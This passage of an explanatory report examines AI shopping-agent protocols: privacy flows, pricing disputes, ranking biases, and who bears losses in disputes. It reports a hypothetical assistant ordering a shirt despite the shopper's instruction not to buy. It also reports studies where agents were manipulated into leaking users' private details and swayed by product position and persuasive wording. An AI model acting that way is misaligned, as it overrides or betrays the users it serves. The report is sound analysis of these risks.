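Identity linking moves more data than any of these fields, and in both directions. The assistant's company first reads which permissions the shop offers, then sends the user to the shop's sign-in page to log in and approve the request. After approval, the shop issues a token, which the assistant attaches to later requests so that the shop recognises the user.

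The August 2026 version of UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* describes three levels of access. Anyone can browse a public catalogue. A recognised assistant can fill a basket or check out as a guest. A signed-in user gets saved addresses, full order history and "personalized pricing". The shop can then connect the request with everything in the user's account. It may send loyalty status, saved payment methods and profile details to the assistant's company, but should send only what the transaction needs.

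UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026), published in January, proposed asking users to approve every permission UCP might require, whether or not the shop supported it. The August version lets an assistant request only the permissions it intends to use. This is an improvement, but a shop can still personalise what it shows. Once the user has signed in, the shop can apply member prices and other account benefits whatever permissions the user granted.

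Under UCP, shops should also invite users to sign in when signing in would give the user something useful, with a message such as "Sign in for member pricing and personalized results." Users who decline can still use whatever the shop offers to guests, but a shop may require an account for any operation. A wholesaler, for example, could require one for every sale.

A newer option lets the assistant link a user to a shop without a visit to the shop's sign-in page, provided the user already has an account with an identity provider that the shop trusts. The provider must first check that the user has authorised sharing with that particular shop. Shopify's *Buyer linked tokens* documents this arrangement with Shop, Shopify's own consumer service, as the provider. Hardly any shops offered identity linking in April, and it could spread much faster this way than through separate sign-ins at each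 shop.

### The dispute over "personalized upselling"

A public argument about these data flows began as soon as Google announced UCP in January 2026. Lindsay Owens, who runs the economic policy think tank Groundwork Collaborative, wrote on X that Google's plans included "personalized upselling". Owens took this to mean analysing people's chats to overcharge them. UCP's roadmap did include ways for shops to make personalised recommendations and upsells "based on user context".

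Google replied on X on 12 January that the claims about pricing were wrong. It said that it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It also said that upselling meant showing people premium products they might like, and that a pilot called Direct Offers could only lower a price or add a benefit such as free shipping. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Google's Business Agent, which lets shoppers chat with a retailer, could not change prices based on individual data.

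Google and Owens were partly arguing about different things. Google denied that anyone would pay more than the public price, while Owens objects to using personal data to charge different people different prices at all. Google's rule only caps the price. If the dealer's website lists the pump at £60, the dealer can't charge £65 on Google, but it can offer the pump to one shopper at £52 and leave another paying £60. The dealer could also raise its website price and then discount selectively.

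They also disagreed about a sentence in the January identity-linking document, which advised that "scope complexity should be hidden in the consent screen". Google's spokesperson told TechCrunch that this meant combining several technical actions into one request. The document supports that explanation, as it lists six operations on a checkout, including creating, updating and cancelling it, and suggests replacing them with the single line "Allow [platform] to manage checkout sessions". Few people would want to approve the six separately.

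Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Google's chief executive about the matter on 3 February. Warren (2026) asked twelve questions, with answers due by 17 February. She asked what data Google and the retailers would give each other, how they would obtain consent, whether Google would merge Gemini chats with data from Gmail or Maps, whether shoppers would see individual prices, and how anyone could opt out. She also asked whether the pricing rule Google had cited in its defence contractually obliged retailers to charge the same on their own sites.

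The letter claims more than its evidence supports in two places. Warren took the consent-screen sentence to mean that people's ability to choose which retailer data they share would be hidden, but the sentence was about how to display the permissions. The press release, Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google’s New AI Shopping Partnerships* (2026), repeats this reading but omits the letter's acknowledgement that users apparently have to authorise any sharing. Warren also wrote that Google had "admitted" it would use sensitive data for upselling, but the post she cited defended upselling without mentioning health or financial data.

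Warren's questions were still good, and Google does not appear to have published a reply. The August version of the standard fixed the worst part of the January text, the request for every permission, but there's no evidence that Warren's letter caused the change. Permissions are still bundled. The August text recommends grouping related permissions in understandable terms, and Google's merchant guide, *Identity linking*, calls for a "single, bundled consent screen". The permissions Google requires there include reading order data as well as managing a checkout. A shopper who wants the assistant to buy a pump but not to read past orders may reasonably want to approve each permission separately.

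In *Your Data, Their Profit*, testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 4 August, Owens (2026) returned to the subject and dismissed Google's pricing rule as a promise from a platform "whose paying customers are retailers". Owens described a hypothetical parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and then orders a thermometer and medicine, and suggested that an assistant with information about the urgency could charge that parent more.

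The fever example is hypothetical, and the testimony documents no case of a personalised price charged through UCP. Its evidence that companies use personal data this way comes from outside UCP. It cites a New York hotel room listed at over $800 a night for users in San Francisco and $318 for users in Kansas City, and a 2025 Federal Trade Commission report in which firms selling pricing tools advertised revenue growth of 2–5%. Personalised pricing through assistants is a plausible worry, both because of this evidence and because UCP lets a shop use context, eligibility claims and a signed-in account when it sets a price. But the same features deliver student discounts and member prices, and so far nobody has shown a shop using them to charge someone more.

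Owens also proposes treating AI agents like human brokers and estate agents, who must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts. Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill along these lines in June. The duty to disclose would cover the commission, which A2A's card has no field for. Other laws limit how a shop may use the data it receives. In July, New Jersey enacted a law that bars retailers from using personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials. A shop there can still receive a UCP context field, but it can't use it to set individual prices for these goods.

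### How much agents give away

Disclosure rules matter less if assistants reveal private information whenever another agent asks politely. Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) tested this in *ConVerse*, a set of simulated conversations about travel, property and insurance. In each, a personal assistant working for one of twelve fictional users talked to an outside service provider's agent. The researchers embedded 611 attempts to extract private information in otherwise plausible exchanges. For example, a travel agent might ask for medical details while discussing a booking. Across seven leading models, the attempts succeeded in up to 88% of cases, and the more capable models leaked more.

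The 88% is the worst result, not an average, and comes from conversations in which the other agent was trying to extract secrets. A second experiment, *MAGPIE* (2025), had no attacker. Juneja and colleagues gave groups of agents 200 tasks that they could complete only by cooperating. Each task involved private information, and the researchers explicitly told the agents what to keep to themselves. GPT-5 still leaked up to 35% of the sensitive information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 51%.

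Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better. *ConVerse* gives some reason for doubt, since the more capable models it tested leaked more. A helpful assistant tends to answer reasonable-sounding questions, and the other side in a negotiation can ask many of them.

These results favour protocols that restrict what an assistant can say. An assistant has fewer chances to mention its owner's divorce in a form with boxes for a part number and a delivery date than in a free-text field like UCP's intent or an A2A message, which can contain any text. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi et al., 2025) builds on this idea with software that sits between the assistant and the outside agent, confines the exchange to a fixed language, and reduces personal data to the level of detail the task needs. The drawback is that somebody has to design the boxes, and an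 unusual request may not fit any of them.

### Do Not Track

The dispute over Do Not Track, a web browser setting, shows what can happen when a privacy rule depends on the recipient's goodwill. The setting let a browser send a signal with every request for a web page. A value of 1 meant the user didn't want to be tracked, 0 meant the user consented to tracking, and no signal meant the user had expressed no preference. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff backed the idea in 2010, and Mozilla added it to Firefox in 2011, off by default.

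The signal asked websites and advertisers not to track users but couldn't block tracking itself, so it worked only if they agreed. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the large American advertising groups, said at a White House event that its members would honour the signal where users had made a deliberate choice. With the setting off by default, most people would never turn it on, so the promise would have cost advertisers little.

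Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. The advertisers refused to honour it, arguing that it now expressed Microsoft's preference and not the user's. The draft standard supported this argument, since it required a deliberate choice by the user. Roy Fielding, one of the draft's editors, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Microsoft's defenders could reply that leaving the setting off didn't express the user's preference either. Most users had made no choice, and the dispute was about which side would benefit from that.

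Advertisers won the dispute over Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the W3C group writing the standard in 2013, and Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in 2015. The group closed in January 2019 without completing a standard, because too few websites had adopted the signal. Apple removed it from Safari that year, partly because websites could use the setting to help identify people. Firefox dropped it in 2025.

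UCP's advice that context should not identify the buyer has a similar weakness, since a shop that receives too much has little reason to complain. AP2's fingerprints protect the buyer better because the dealer can't misuse a limit that it can't read. Where the shop needs data such as a delivery address, Do Not Track's successor, Global Privacy Control, is the more promising model. Like Do Not Track, it is only a browser signal, but California law requires many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a state case accusing it of ignoring such requests, among other things. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer such a setting, though users will still have to turn it on.

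## Which agent is found, heard and served first

The dishwasher owner's assistant has to find parts dealers, choose which ones to ask, decide when it has enough offers, and order while the pump is still in stock. At each step, some dealer or customer comes first, and the protocols seldom determine which one.

### From search to the last pump in stock

Ghumare notes that every tool looks for an A2A agent by first trying the Agent Card's fixed address. This helps only if the assistant already knows the dealer's domain. To find other dealers, the assistant needs either a registry, which is a directory of agents, or a list that its developer set up in advance. A2A permits both. A developer who puts three dealers on such a list has largely decided which dealers can compete before any user asks for one.

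Ghumare's list of what A2A standardises does not cover how a registry ranks agents. The registry's operator can therefore sort dealers by name, by customer rating or by how much they pay.

Under UCP, a shop and an assistant compare the features they support, a step that PPC Land calls capability discovery. The assistant can then search the shop's catalogue in a standard format. The company running the assistant decides which shops to search and how to rank their products.

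OpenAI's merchant guide, *Agentic Commerce*, says that approved merchants using the Agentic Commerce Protocol with ChatGPT send OpenAI a file of their products, prices and stock levels, which they refresh daily. OpenAI tells merchants that reviews, rich media and "performance signals" improve their ranking, which probably favours established sellers over new ones.

The resulting lists can be very short. In April, PPC Land reported that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, narrows its recommendations to about five products. With a cutoff like that, a dealer ranked just below it is left out, the same as one ranked far below.

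| Step | A2A | UCP | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Fixes the card's address; allows registries and preset lists | Fixes how a shop and an assistant compare features | Fixes the format of the product file; OpenAI chooses whose files ChatGPT accepts |
| Ranking them | No rule | Standard search within a shop; the assistant's company ranks the shops | The AI company ranks products and sellers |
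| Reading offers | No required order or waiting period | No required order or waiting period | No required order or waiting period |
| Allocating the last item | The remote agent may reject a task | The shop decides | The merchant accepts or declines each order |

Speed of delivery also depends on a default. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the checkout offers standard delivery in four to five days for $1 and express delivery in one to two days for $5, with the cheaper option already selected. That suits most people, but a buyer who needs the item sooner has to rely on the assistant to switch to express.

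### One repair appointment, three possible winners

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each want a repair firm's last appointment of the week. The firm normally charges €40, but Anna would pay up to €90, Ben €60 and Carla €50. Carla's agent is the fastest. Ben has waited longest, because the firm had no room for him last week.

| Rule | Winner | Value to the winner | Price | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
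| Arrival order | Carla | €50 | €40 | €10 |
| Auction | Anna | €90 | €60 | €30 |
| Waiting time | Ben | €60 | €40 | €20 |

The auction here uses sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Anna therefore pays Ben's €60.

Serving requests in the order they arrive treats them all alike and ignores how much anyone can pay. Among people, it also favours those who care enough to ring at eight in the morning. Agents remove that effort, so the firm can infer very little about how much Carla cares if her agent won because it checks for cancellations every second, as it may have done.

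The auction serves whoever would pay most. This creates the most total value if a euro matters equally to all three people, but a euro may matter more to some than to others. Ben might have offered only €60 because he is short of money, while Anna could spend €90 without noticing. The firm also has its own reason to prefer an auction, since it collects €20 more than its usual charge.

Ranking requests by waiting time gives priority to people who have already put up with a delay. The firm would need to define when a wait begins. Otherwise, agents could join every repair firm's queue months in advance in case something breaks, since waiting takes them no effort.

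Under these rules, need affects priority only when it leads to a higher bid. The firm could ask each agent how urgent the repair is, but every agent would have a reason to say it is very urgent. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gives some support for this worry. In its experiments, agents extensively misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign school places. Under this method, schools first admit the children who ranked them first, so a family that lists a popular school first and doesn't get in may find its second choice full. Families can therefore get a better result by lying about their first choice.

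In the same experiments, agents did well under "strategy-proof" rules, where nobody gains by lying, and these rules worked even better with agents than with people. The experiments concerned matching, but the sealed-bid auction above is also strategy-proof. Ben's agent could beat Anna by bidding €95, but Ben would then pay €90 for a visit worth €60 to him. If Anna's agent bid €55 to save money, she would lose the visit to Ben.

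A2A is compatible with all three rules. The firm's agent could keep the requests open until noon and then choose a winner, but someone has to build that. Arrival order is therefore the likely default, as it was for the last pump, and under that rule Carla wins. Crediting Ben's wait takes the most work. His agent can reuse an identifier that links a new task to last week's conversation, but the firm must still record the delay and decide to count it.

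### Agents tend to take the first offer

Speed also matters when the assistant chooses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., October 2025) reports experiments with a simulated market built mostly by Microsoft researchers. Assistants shopping for customers dealt with agents representing Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. The assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. A purchase was worth twice the items' average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. For example, if a meal cost $20 on average, an assistant that bought it for $18 scored 22 points (40 minus 18). If the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the same purchase scored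 minus 18.

The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. Assistants chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. GPT-4.1 did so least often, choosing the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues counted which offer won by order of arrival and report no separate trial in which a clearly better offer came late, so these figures don't show how often an assistant passed up a better deal. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't harm the customer, but it matters a great deal to the businesses that replied later.

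Customers also seem to have lost out, though the evidence is indirect. When the researchers raised the number of search results in the restaurant market from three to a hundred, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers. This can only partly explain the drop, because most models contacted just a few businesses however many the search returned. Some may have guessed badly about which businesses to contact.

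Search quality made a large difference. When the search supplied the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. An assistant that compares dealers well can still do badly if a registry or platform sends it to the wrong ones.

A marketplace could stop rewarding speed without a new version of A2A by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together. The assistant would still read the offers as a list, so their order might matter. In Bansal and colleagues' test of search results, order had little effect on the choices of GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose about equally among three identical businesses. But the small model Qwen3-4B picked the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

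### Position, labels and sales copy

A second study, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), found that position mattered much more. The researchers built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They recorded just under 4,000 choices by each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because positions and labels were random, differences in product quality can't explain the effects.

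Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner of the page, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For both Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini, the same move offset a price rise of only about 17%.

Labels also affected which products were selected. If a product had a 10% chance of selection, adding a "Sponsored" label reduced it to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model, while an "Overall Pick" label raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. A shopping site that gives such a label to its own products, or to sellers that pay for its delivery services, could redirect many purchases without changing any prices.

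The effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain text list, similar to the data an assistant receives through a shopping protocol. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the top of the list, and Gemini favoured the third position. Instructing the models to ignore position made little difference. Instructing them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some of the position effect remained.

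Newer evidence suggests that careful reasoning weakens these effects. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, August 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions with five models to data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did. They were less likely to inspect products lower down the list, but less so than people, and products in the middle fared worst. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at lower reasoning effort.

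Reasoning costs money, so an assistant's maker has to decide how much of it each customer gets. If free users get less, the order of the list will probably affect their assistants' choices more than those of paying users' assistants. This is an inference, because Wadi and Ma compared effort settings, not subscriptions.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured these influences as price premiums. They showed agents two closely matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. Most of the models tested were older. GPT-4o chose whichever product came first in 56.3% of trials, and about 65% when the descriptions gave it little information. For models that were highly sensitive to price, being listed first was worth a premium of at most 3.2%. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for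 two small models that were largely insensitive to price.

These premiums are mostly far below the doubling that Allouah and colleagues estimated, but the two experiments differ too much to show that the problem has shrunk. Choosing between two products is much easier than choosing from a full page, and GPT-4o is older than the models in the 2025 study.

Sales claims sometimes mattered more than position. Buecheler and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth a 19.8% premium on headphones, while "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%. The expert recommendation was worth only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, so the same claim could bring a dealer very different results depending on which assistant reads it.

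More recent models are also susceptible to wording. In 2026, Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 influence techniques on seven models, including GPT-5.4. The techniques changed the framing of comparison articles but not the products' specifications. The most effective technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. A registry with a perfectly fair order would not prevent this, because the influence is in the text the agent reads.

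### What platforms say about paid placement

Google sells a form of placement in agent shopping through its Direct Offers pilot. PPC Land describes the pilot as an attempt to insert advertising into AI Mode when a shopper is close to buying. The retailer sets up an offer, and Google's software determines when it appears.

The buyer may well benefit from such an offer, but a discount isn't always the best deal. Suppose one dealer advertises a pump at £52, reduced from £60, while another charges everybody £50. If the assistant highlights the special offer and the buyer stops looking, the buyer pays £2 too much. The second dealer could advertise a discount too, but it would have to raise its usual price or cut its margin.

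OpenAI took a different position when it launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. It said that ChatGPT's product results were organic, unsponsored and ranked by relevance, and that products available through Instant Checkout would get no preference. When several merchants sold the same product, however, OpenAI's policy was to rank them on factors including availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether the merchant offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI charged merchants a fee on Instant Checkout purchases.

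A dealer without Instant Checkout could therefore rank below one that had it, even if both charged £52 for the same pump. According to PPC Land, Walmart reported in March 2026 that Instant Checkout converted three times worse than links to its own site. This casts some doubt on one defence OpenAI could offer, that buyers like to pay without leaving the chat.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to test adverts in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and prevent them from influencing what the answers say. This policy protects a person who reads the answer and can see which part is an advert. An assistant that buys without showing its owner a page needs the same label in the data it receives. Even then, the label may not offset the advantage the seller paid for. In Allouah and colleagues' trials, a "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's sales, while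 a better position could multiply them.

Paid recommendations may also work better in conversation than in a list. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a chatbot's active persuasion led many more people to choose sponsored ebooks than search placement did. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the groups, so this measure gave no clear sign that people persuaded by the chatbot valued their books less.

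### First look and last look in advertising auctions

Online display advertising shows how valuable the order of bidding can be. When someone opens a news page, software auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second. Many publishers used Google's ad server to choose the winning advert, and Google also owned AdX, one of the exchanges competing to supply that advert.

For years, AdX could buy an ad space before rival exchanges could make live bids, an advantage the industry called "first look." AdX had to beat only the publisher's estimate of what those rivals would pay, which usually came from past averages. If the estimate was $1.50 per thousand views, AdX could win with $1.60, even when a rival would have paid $3 for that particular reader.

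Publishers responded with header bidding, which collected live bids from several exchanges before Google's ad server chose an ad. They entered the best bid into the server as the price to beat. AdX could see that price, which gave it a "last look". If the best rival bid was $2.00, AdX could win with $2.01, and the rival had no chance to raise its bid. The last look seems to have begun partly as a side effect of connecting header bidding to older software. Google ended it in 2019, when it changed the auction's format.

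On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied these two products together, but rejected a claim about the networks advertisers use to buy space.

An assistant could also give a dealer a last look. Suppose it shows the best quote for the pump, £52, to a dealer that pays the assistant's maker a commission, and asks if the dealer can beat it. The dealer offers £51, and the owner saves a pound. Ordinary haggling works this way, and doing it once does the owner no harm. But if the assistant does it every time, the other dealers will learn that a low quote mostly helps their competitor, and they may stop making low quotes. The owner would eventually pay more without seeing why.

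The court's decision depended on Google's power in particular markets and on the tie between its products, so it doesn't make it illegal to ask one dealer first or last. A shopper who distrusts one assistant may also be able to switch to another more easily than a publisher could replace its ad server. The case suggests that this kind of influence can come from outside the protocol committees. Advertising already had an open standard for bid messages, OpenRTB, but it didn't determine which exchange Google's ad server would contact first. UCP's council could likewise standardise every field in an offer while Google, which operates Gemini, still controlled the order in which Gemini requested offers.

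## What counts as evidence in a dispute and who bears the loss

A shopper asks an AI assistant to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The assistant orders one anyway. When the shopper disputes the charge, each company checks its records. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the assistant's maker has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

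In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the hypothetical case of an AI assistant that places an order despite the shopper's instruction not to buy. The shopper gave the assistant access to their account weeks ago, and that permission can still produce a valid token, so the retailer fills the order. The retailer never sees the instruction, which stays with the assistant's maker. UCP's identity linking also relies on tokens, so it doesn't solve this problem by itself.

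To connect the records, Luitel proposes that the assistant's maker sign a statement linking the shopper's account, the agent and the task. The statement would also set limits that other companies' software can check. In this case, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or pass spending power to another agent. The shopper would approve these limits before the agent starts, and the maker would keep the shopper's original words in case the limits don't match them. Every company's records would include the same random reference number for the task. The retailer would check the limits at checkout and block the order, and each company would keep logs that show whether anyone later altered them.

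This is a sketch of a system, and it would work only if retailers agreed to refuse orders they now accept. The reference number also poses a privacy risk, since companies could use it to link one person's activities. Luitel wants the number to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

### How AP2 records a purchase

Google's AP2 already does part of this. Version 0.2 divides a purchase among five roles. The last column of the table lists the records each role may be able to supply in a dispute.

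| Role | Job | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, assembles the basket and makes the purchase | Both mandates and both receipts |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains a signature | None listed |
| Credential provider | Supplies the user's payment details for an approved purchase | Payment mandate and receipt |
| Merchant | Supplies the basket and is responsible for stock and prices | Checkout mandate and receipt |
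| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | Payment mandate and receipt |

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker because a language model may garble or invent details. So the trusted surface, such as a confirmation screen in an app, can't use a language model. Every role must also run its checks in ordinary program code, even if a language model does the rest of its work.

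Suppose the dishwasher's owner wants the assistant to buy the pump without asking again. The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The assistant drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain the owner's limits and the assistant's public key, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the owner, who approves them.
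3. The assistant assembles a basket with the dealer, which signs it at a price of £52.
4. The assistant signs two "closed" mandates for this exact basket. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the dealer's signed basket, so nobody can swap in a different one unnoticed.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate against the owner's limits and releases the payment details.
6. The dealer checks the checkout mandate against its own basket and the owner's limits, then starts the payment.
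7. The dealer issues a checkout receipt, and its payment processor issues a payment receipt.

A receipt can also record a rejection. The assistant must not present the open mandates again unless it holds a rejection receipt for the first attempt. Without this rule, it could use one approval to buy three pumps from three dealers.

Open mandates are unnecessary if the owner is at the screen to approve the closed ones directly. AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job in this case.

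### What the signatures prove

The kind of approval matters most when the assistant picks the wrong thing. If the owner approved the finished basket, the record shows that they agreed to this pump at £52. If they approved only limits, the record shows that they agreed to those limits and the assistant chose a pump within them.

Suppose the assistant buys a pump for a different model of dishwasher. If the owner's limits included the right part number, the dealer's check should have rejected the order, and the dealer has to explain why it went through. If the limits specified only a dishwasher pump for under £60, the purchase passes every check. The owner is left with a useless pump, while the dealer has signed evidence that the order was within the limits.

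AP2 would have stopped the simplest version of the shirt purchase. A merchant using AP2 must receive a suitable checkout mandate before completing a sale, and a shopper who only wanted a search would have had no reason to sign one. But the assistant could still have bought the shirt from a shop that doesn't use AP2, or misread the request as an order and drafted a mandate to match. AP2's overview requires an assistant to repeat back what it thinks it should buy before it acts alone, so the shopper could have caught the mistake, but tapping "approve" without reading would have created evidence against them.

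AP2's specification does not cover how the assistant works out what the user wants, so the signed record starts after the step where the shirt purchase went wrong. Luitel's proposal to keep the shopper's original words would fill this gap, though someone would still have to compare those words with the limits.

The signature may not come from the user. AP2 allows a checker to rely on either a credential belonging to the user or a list of trusted assistant makers. With the list, the merchant is in effect taking the maker's word that the user approved. That may be good enough for a £52 pump, but it means that in a dispute about the assistant, the evidence of approval comes from the company that made it.

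One company can play several or all of the five roles, as long as it takes on the duties of each. The overview's examples are an assistant's maker that supplies the trusted surface inside its own app and one that acts as its own credential provider. A company that did both would run the agent that made the mistake, the screen where the user approved the purchase, and the service that released the money. It still couldn't forge the dealer's signature on the basket. But if a large retailer ran its own assistant and wallet as well as its shop, that independent check would disappear too.

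The list of parties that may be able to supply the records does not include the user. A bank looking into the pump dispute might get the payment mandate, which covers the payment, from the card network. For the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, it would have to ask the dealer or the assistant's maker, and both have an interest in the result. AP2 describes an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate as very useful but leaves it to a later version. AP2 does not currently require anyone to keep the records for a given period or give them to the user.

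### Version 0.1's table of disputes

Google released version 0.1 of AP2 on 16 September 2025, according to *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026), a technical walkthrough. *Protocol Deep Dive* describes a table in the specification as an illustrative liability table, and the specification introduces it as an outline of how liability could be allocated. However, the table lists only a scenario, a description and the key evidence, without identifying the party that should pay. The specification also states that the table isn't a binding contract and that every payment network will set its own liability rules.

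The first two columns below summarise five of the six scenarios. The third adds a question that the listed evidence would leave open.

| Scenario | Evidence in version 0.1 | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant picks blue shoes instead of red, and the user approves the basket | The signed basket, showing blue shoes | Whether a hurried approval should cost the user the price of the shoes |
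| The assistant buys something outside the user's signed limits | The limits, compared with the basket | Whether the assistant's maker or the merchant should pay |
| The user makes a purchase and later calls it fraud | The user's signed mandate | Whether the user really controlled the signing key |
| The merchant takes the money and doesn't deliver | The mandate and payment, with no proof of delivery | What counts as proof of delivery |
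| A fraudster takes over the account | Data from signing in and approving the mandate | Which company should have noticed |

Version 0.1 set out principles for allocating losses. Under these principles, accountability should stay close to existing rules and follow the signed evidence. In the vast majority of cases, the user, the merchant or the issuer (the bank that provided the card) should be accountable. An AI agent should be accountable only if it got a "load bearing decision" wrong.

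The company that makes the assistant is not on that list of three. An AI agent has no money, so presumably its maker would pay in the exceptional cases, but the text doesn't state this. The case for the principle is that banks and merchants already have procedures for disputed payments, and that a startup might never launch an assistant if it had to cover every purchase the assistant made. But only the maker can retrain or redesign an assistant that keeps buying the wrong shoes, and it has less reason to do so if others pay for the mistakes.

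Version 0.2's specification contains neither the table nor these principles. AP2's overview still lists clear accountability as an aim, but describes it as providing evidence to help payment networks develop their own principles. The designers no longer suggest who should bear losses and instead leave that to the networks. This may change little in practice, since the networks would have had the final word anyway.

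### Where losses fall by default

The other protocols also leave most of the question open, and the merchant usually bears the loss first. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* states that a merchant selling through ChatGPT under the Agentic Commerce Protocol is the merchant of record. The merchant therefore appears on the customer's card statement and handles refunds and chargebacks (card payments that the customer's bank reverses after a dispute). OpenAI only asks merchants to report changes to refunds and chargebacks so that ChatGPT shows the right order status.

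These updates notify ChatGPT of a refund but don't give the buyer's assistant a way to ask for one. Stripe describes five building blocks of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, covering checkout, product listings and baskets, payment, sign-in, and order updates, but none for opening a dispute. Before going live, merchants must also pass OpenAI's tests, which require them to handle missing information, an out-of-stock item and a declined card, and to show that a repeated request won't produce a second order. None of the tests covers a buyer who says they never wanted the item.

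Making the merchant responsible helps buyers because they know whom to contact, and the company that took the money can return it. It also matches what happens in an ordinary online shop. But a merchant that did nothing wrong may bear the loss. If ChatGPT misread the request for a shirt, the shop could lose the sale, the postage and perhaps the shirt. It might recover some of this from OpenAI, but only if their contract or the general law allows it, and few small shops can negotiate such a contract.

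A2A gives a dissatisfied buyer even less recourse. If the dealer's agent marks the pump order as completed and the wrong pump arrives, the owner's assistant can't mark the order as disputed, because the protocol has no "disputed" state. The assistant can only complain in a new task, which the dealer's agent may reject without giving a reason.

Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, notes that the card networks wrote their public dispute rules for human buyers and barely mention agents. Most disputes over agent purchases are therefore handled like disputes over other online card payments. The merchant bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or unless authentication (an extra check by the bank, such as a code sent to the customer's phone) has moved liability for fraud to the card's issuer.

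AP2's records will probably help merchants under these rules, because a shop that can produce a signed mandate should win more disputes than one with only an order number. The shop will deserve to win against customers who knowingly bought the item and lied about it, but it will also win against some who approved a muddled basket in a hurry. Better records therefore shift losses from merchants to customers even if the liability rule stays the same.

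The merchant also has some control over how much evidence it gets. Under AP2, it can require the user to confirm an unclear purchase, and any party can demand an extra identity check. In one example from version 0.1, a user authorises an assistant to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The merchant finds three sets of seats that qualify. It can ask the user to choose, which gives it a signed approval of the exact tickets, or it can sell the cheapest set. Asking protects both sides from a dispute, but the merchant may lose the sale if the user doesn't answer.

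Consumer law overrides some of these arrangements, and the results differ considerably between countries. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use doesn't count as unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A retailer could argue that the shopper gave the assistant access to the account and that no outsider could see the instruction not to buy. The shopper could reply that this instruction set the limits of the assistant's authority. How a court would apply this rule about people to software is unsettled.

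A shopper in the UK could probably avoid the dispute, because buyers there can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The shirt might then cost them only the return postage. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a particular date, which are among the more expensive mistakes an assistant might make.

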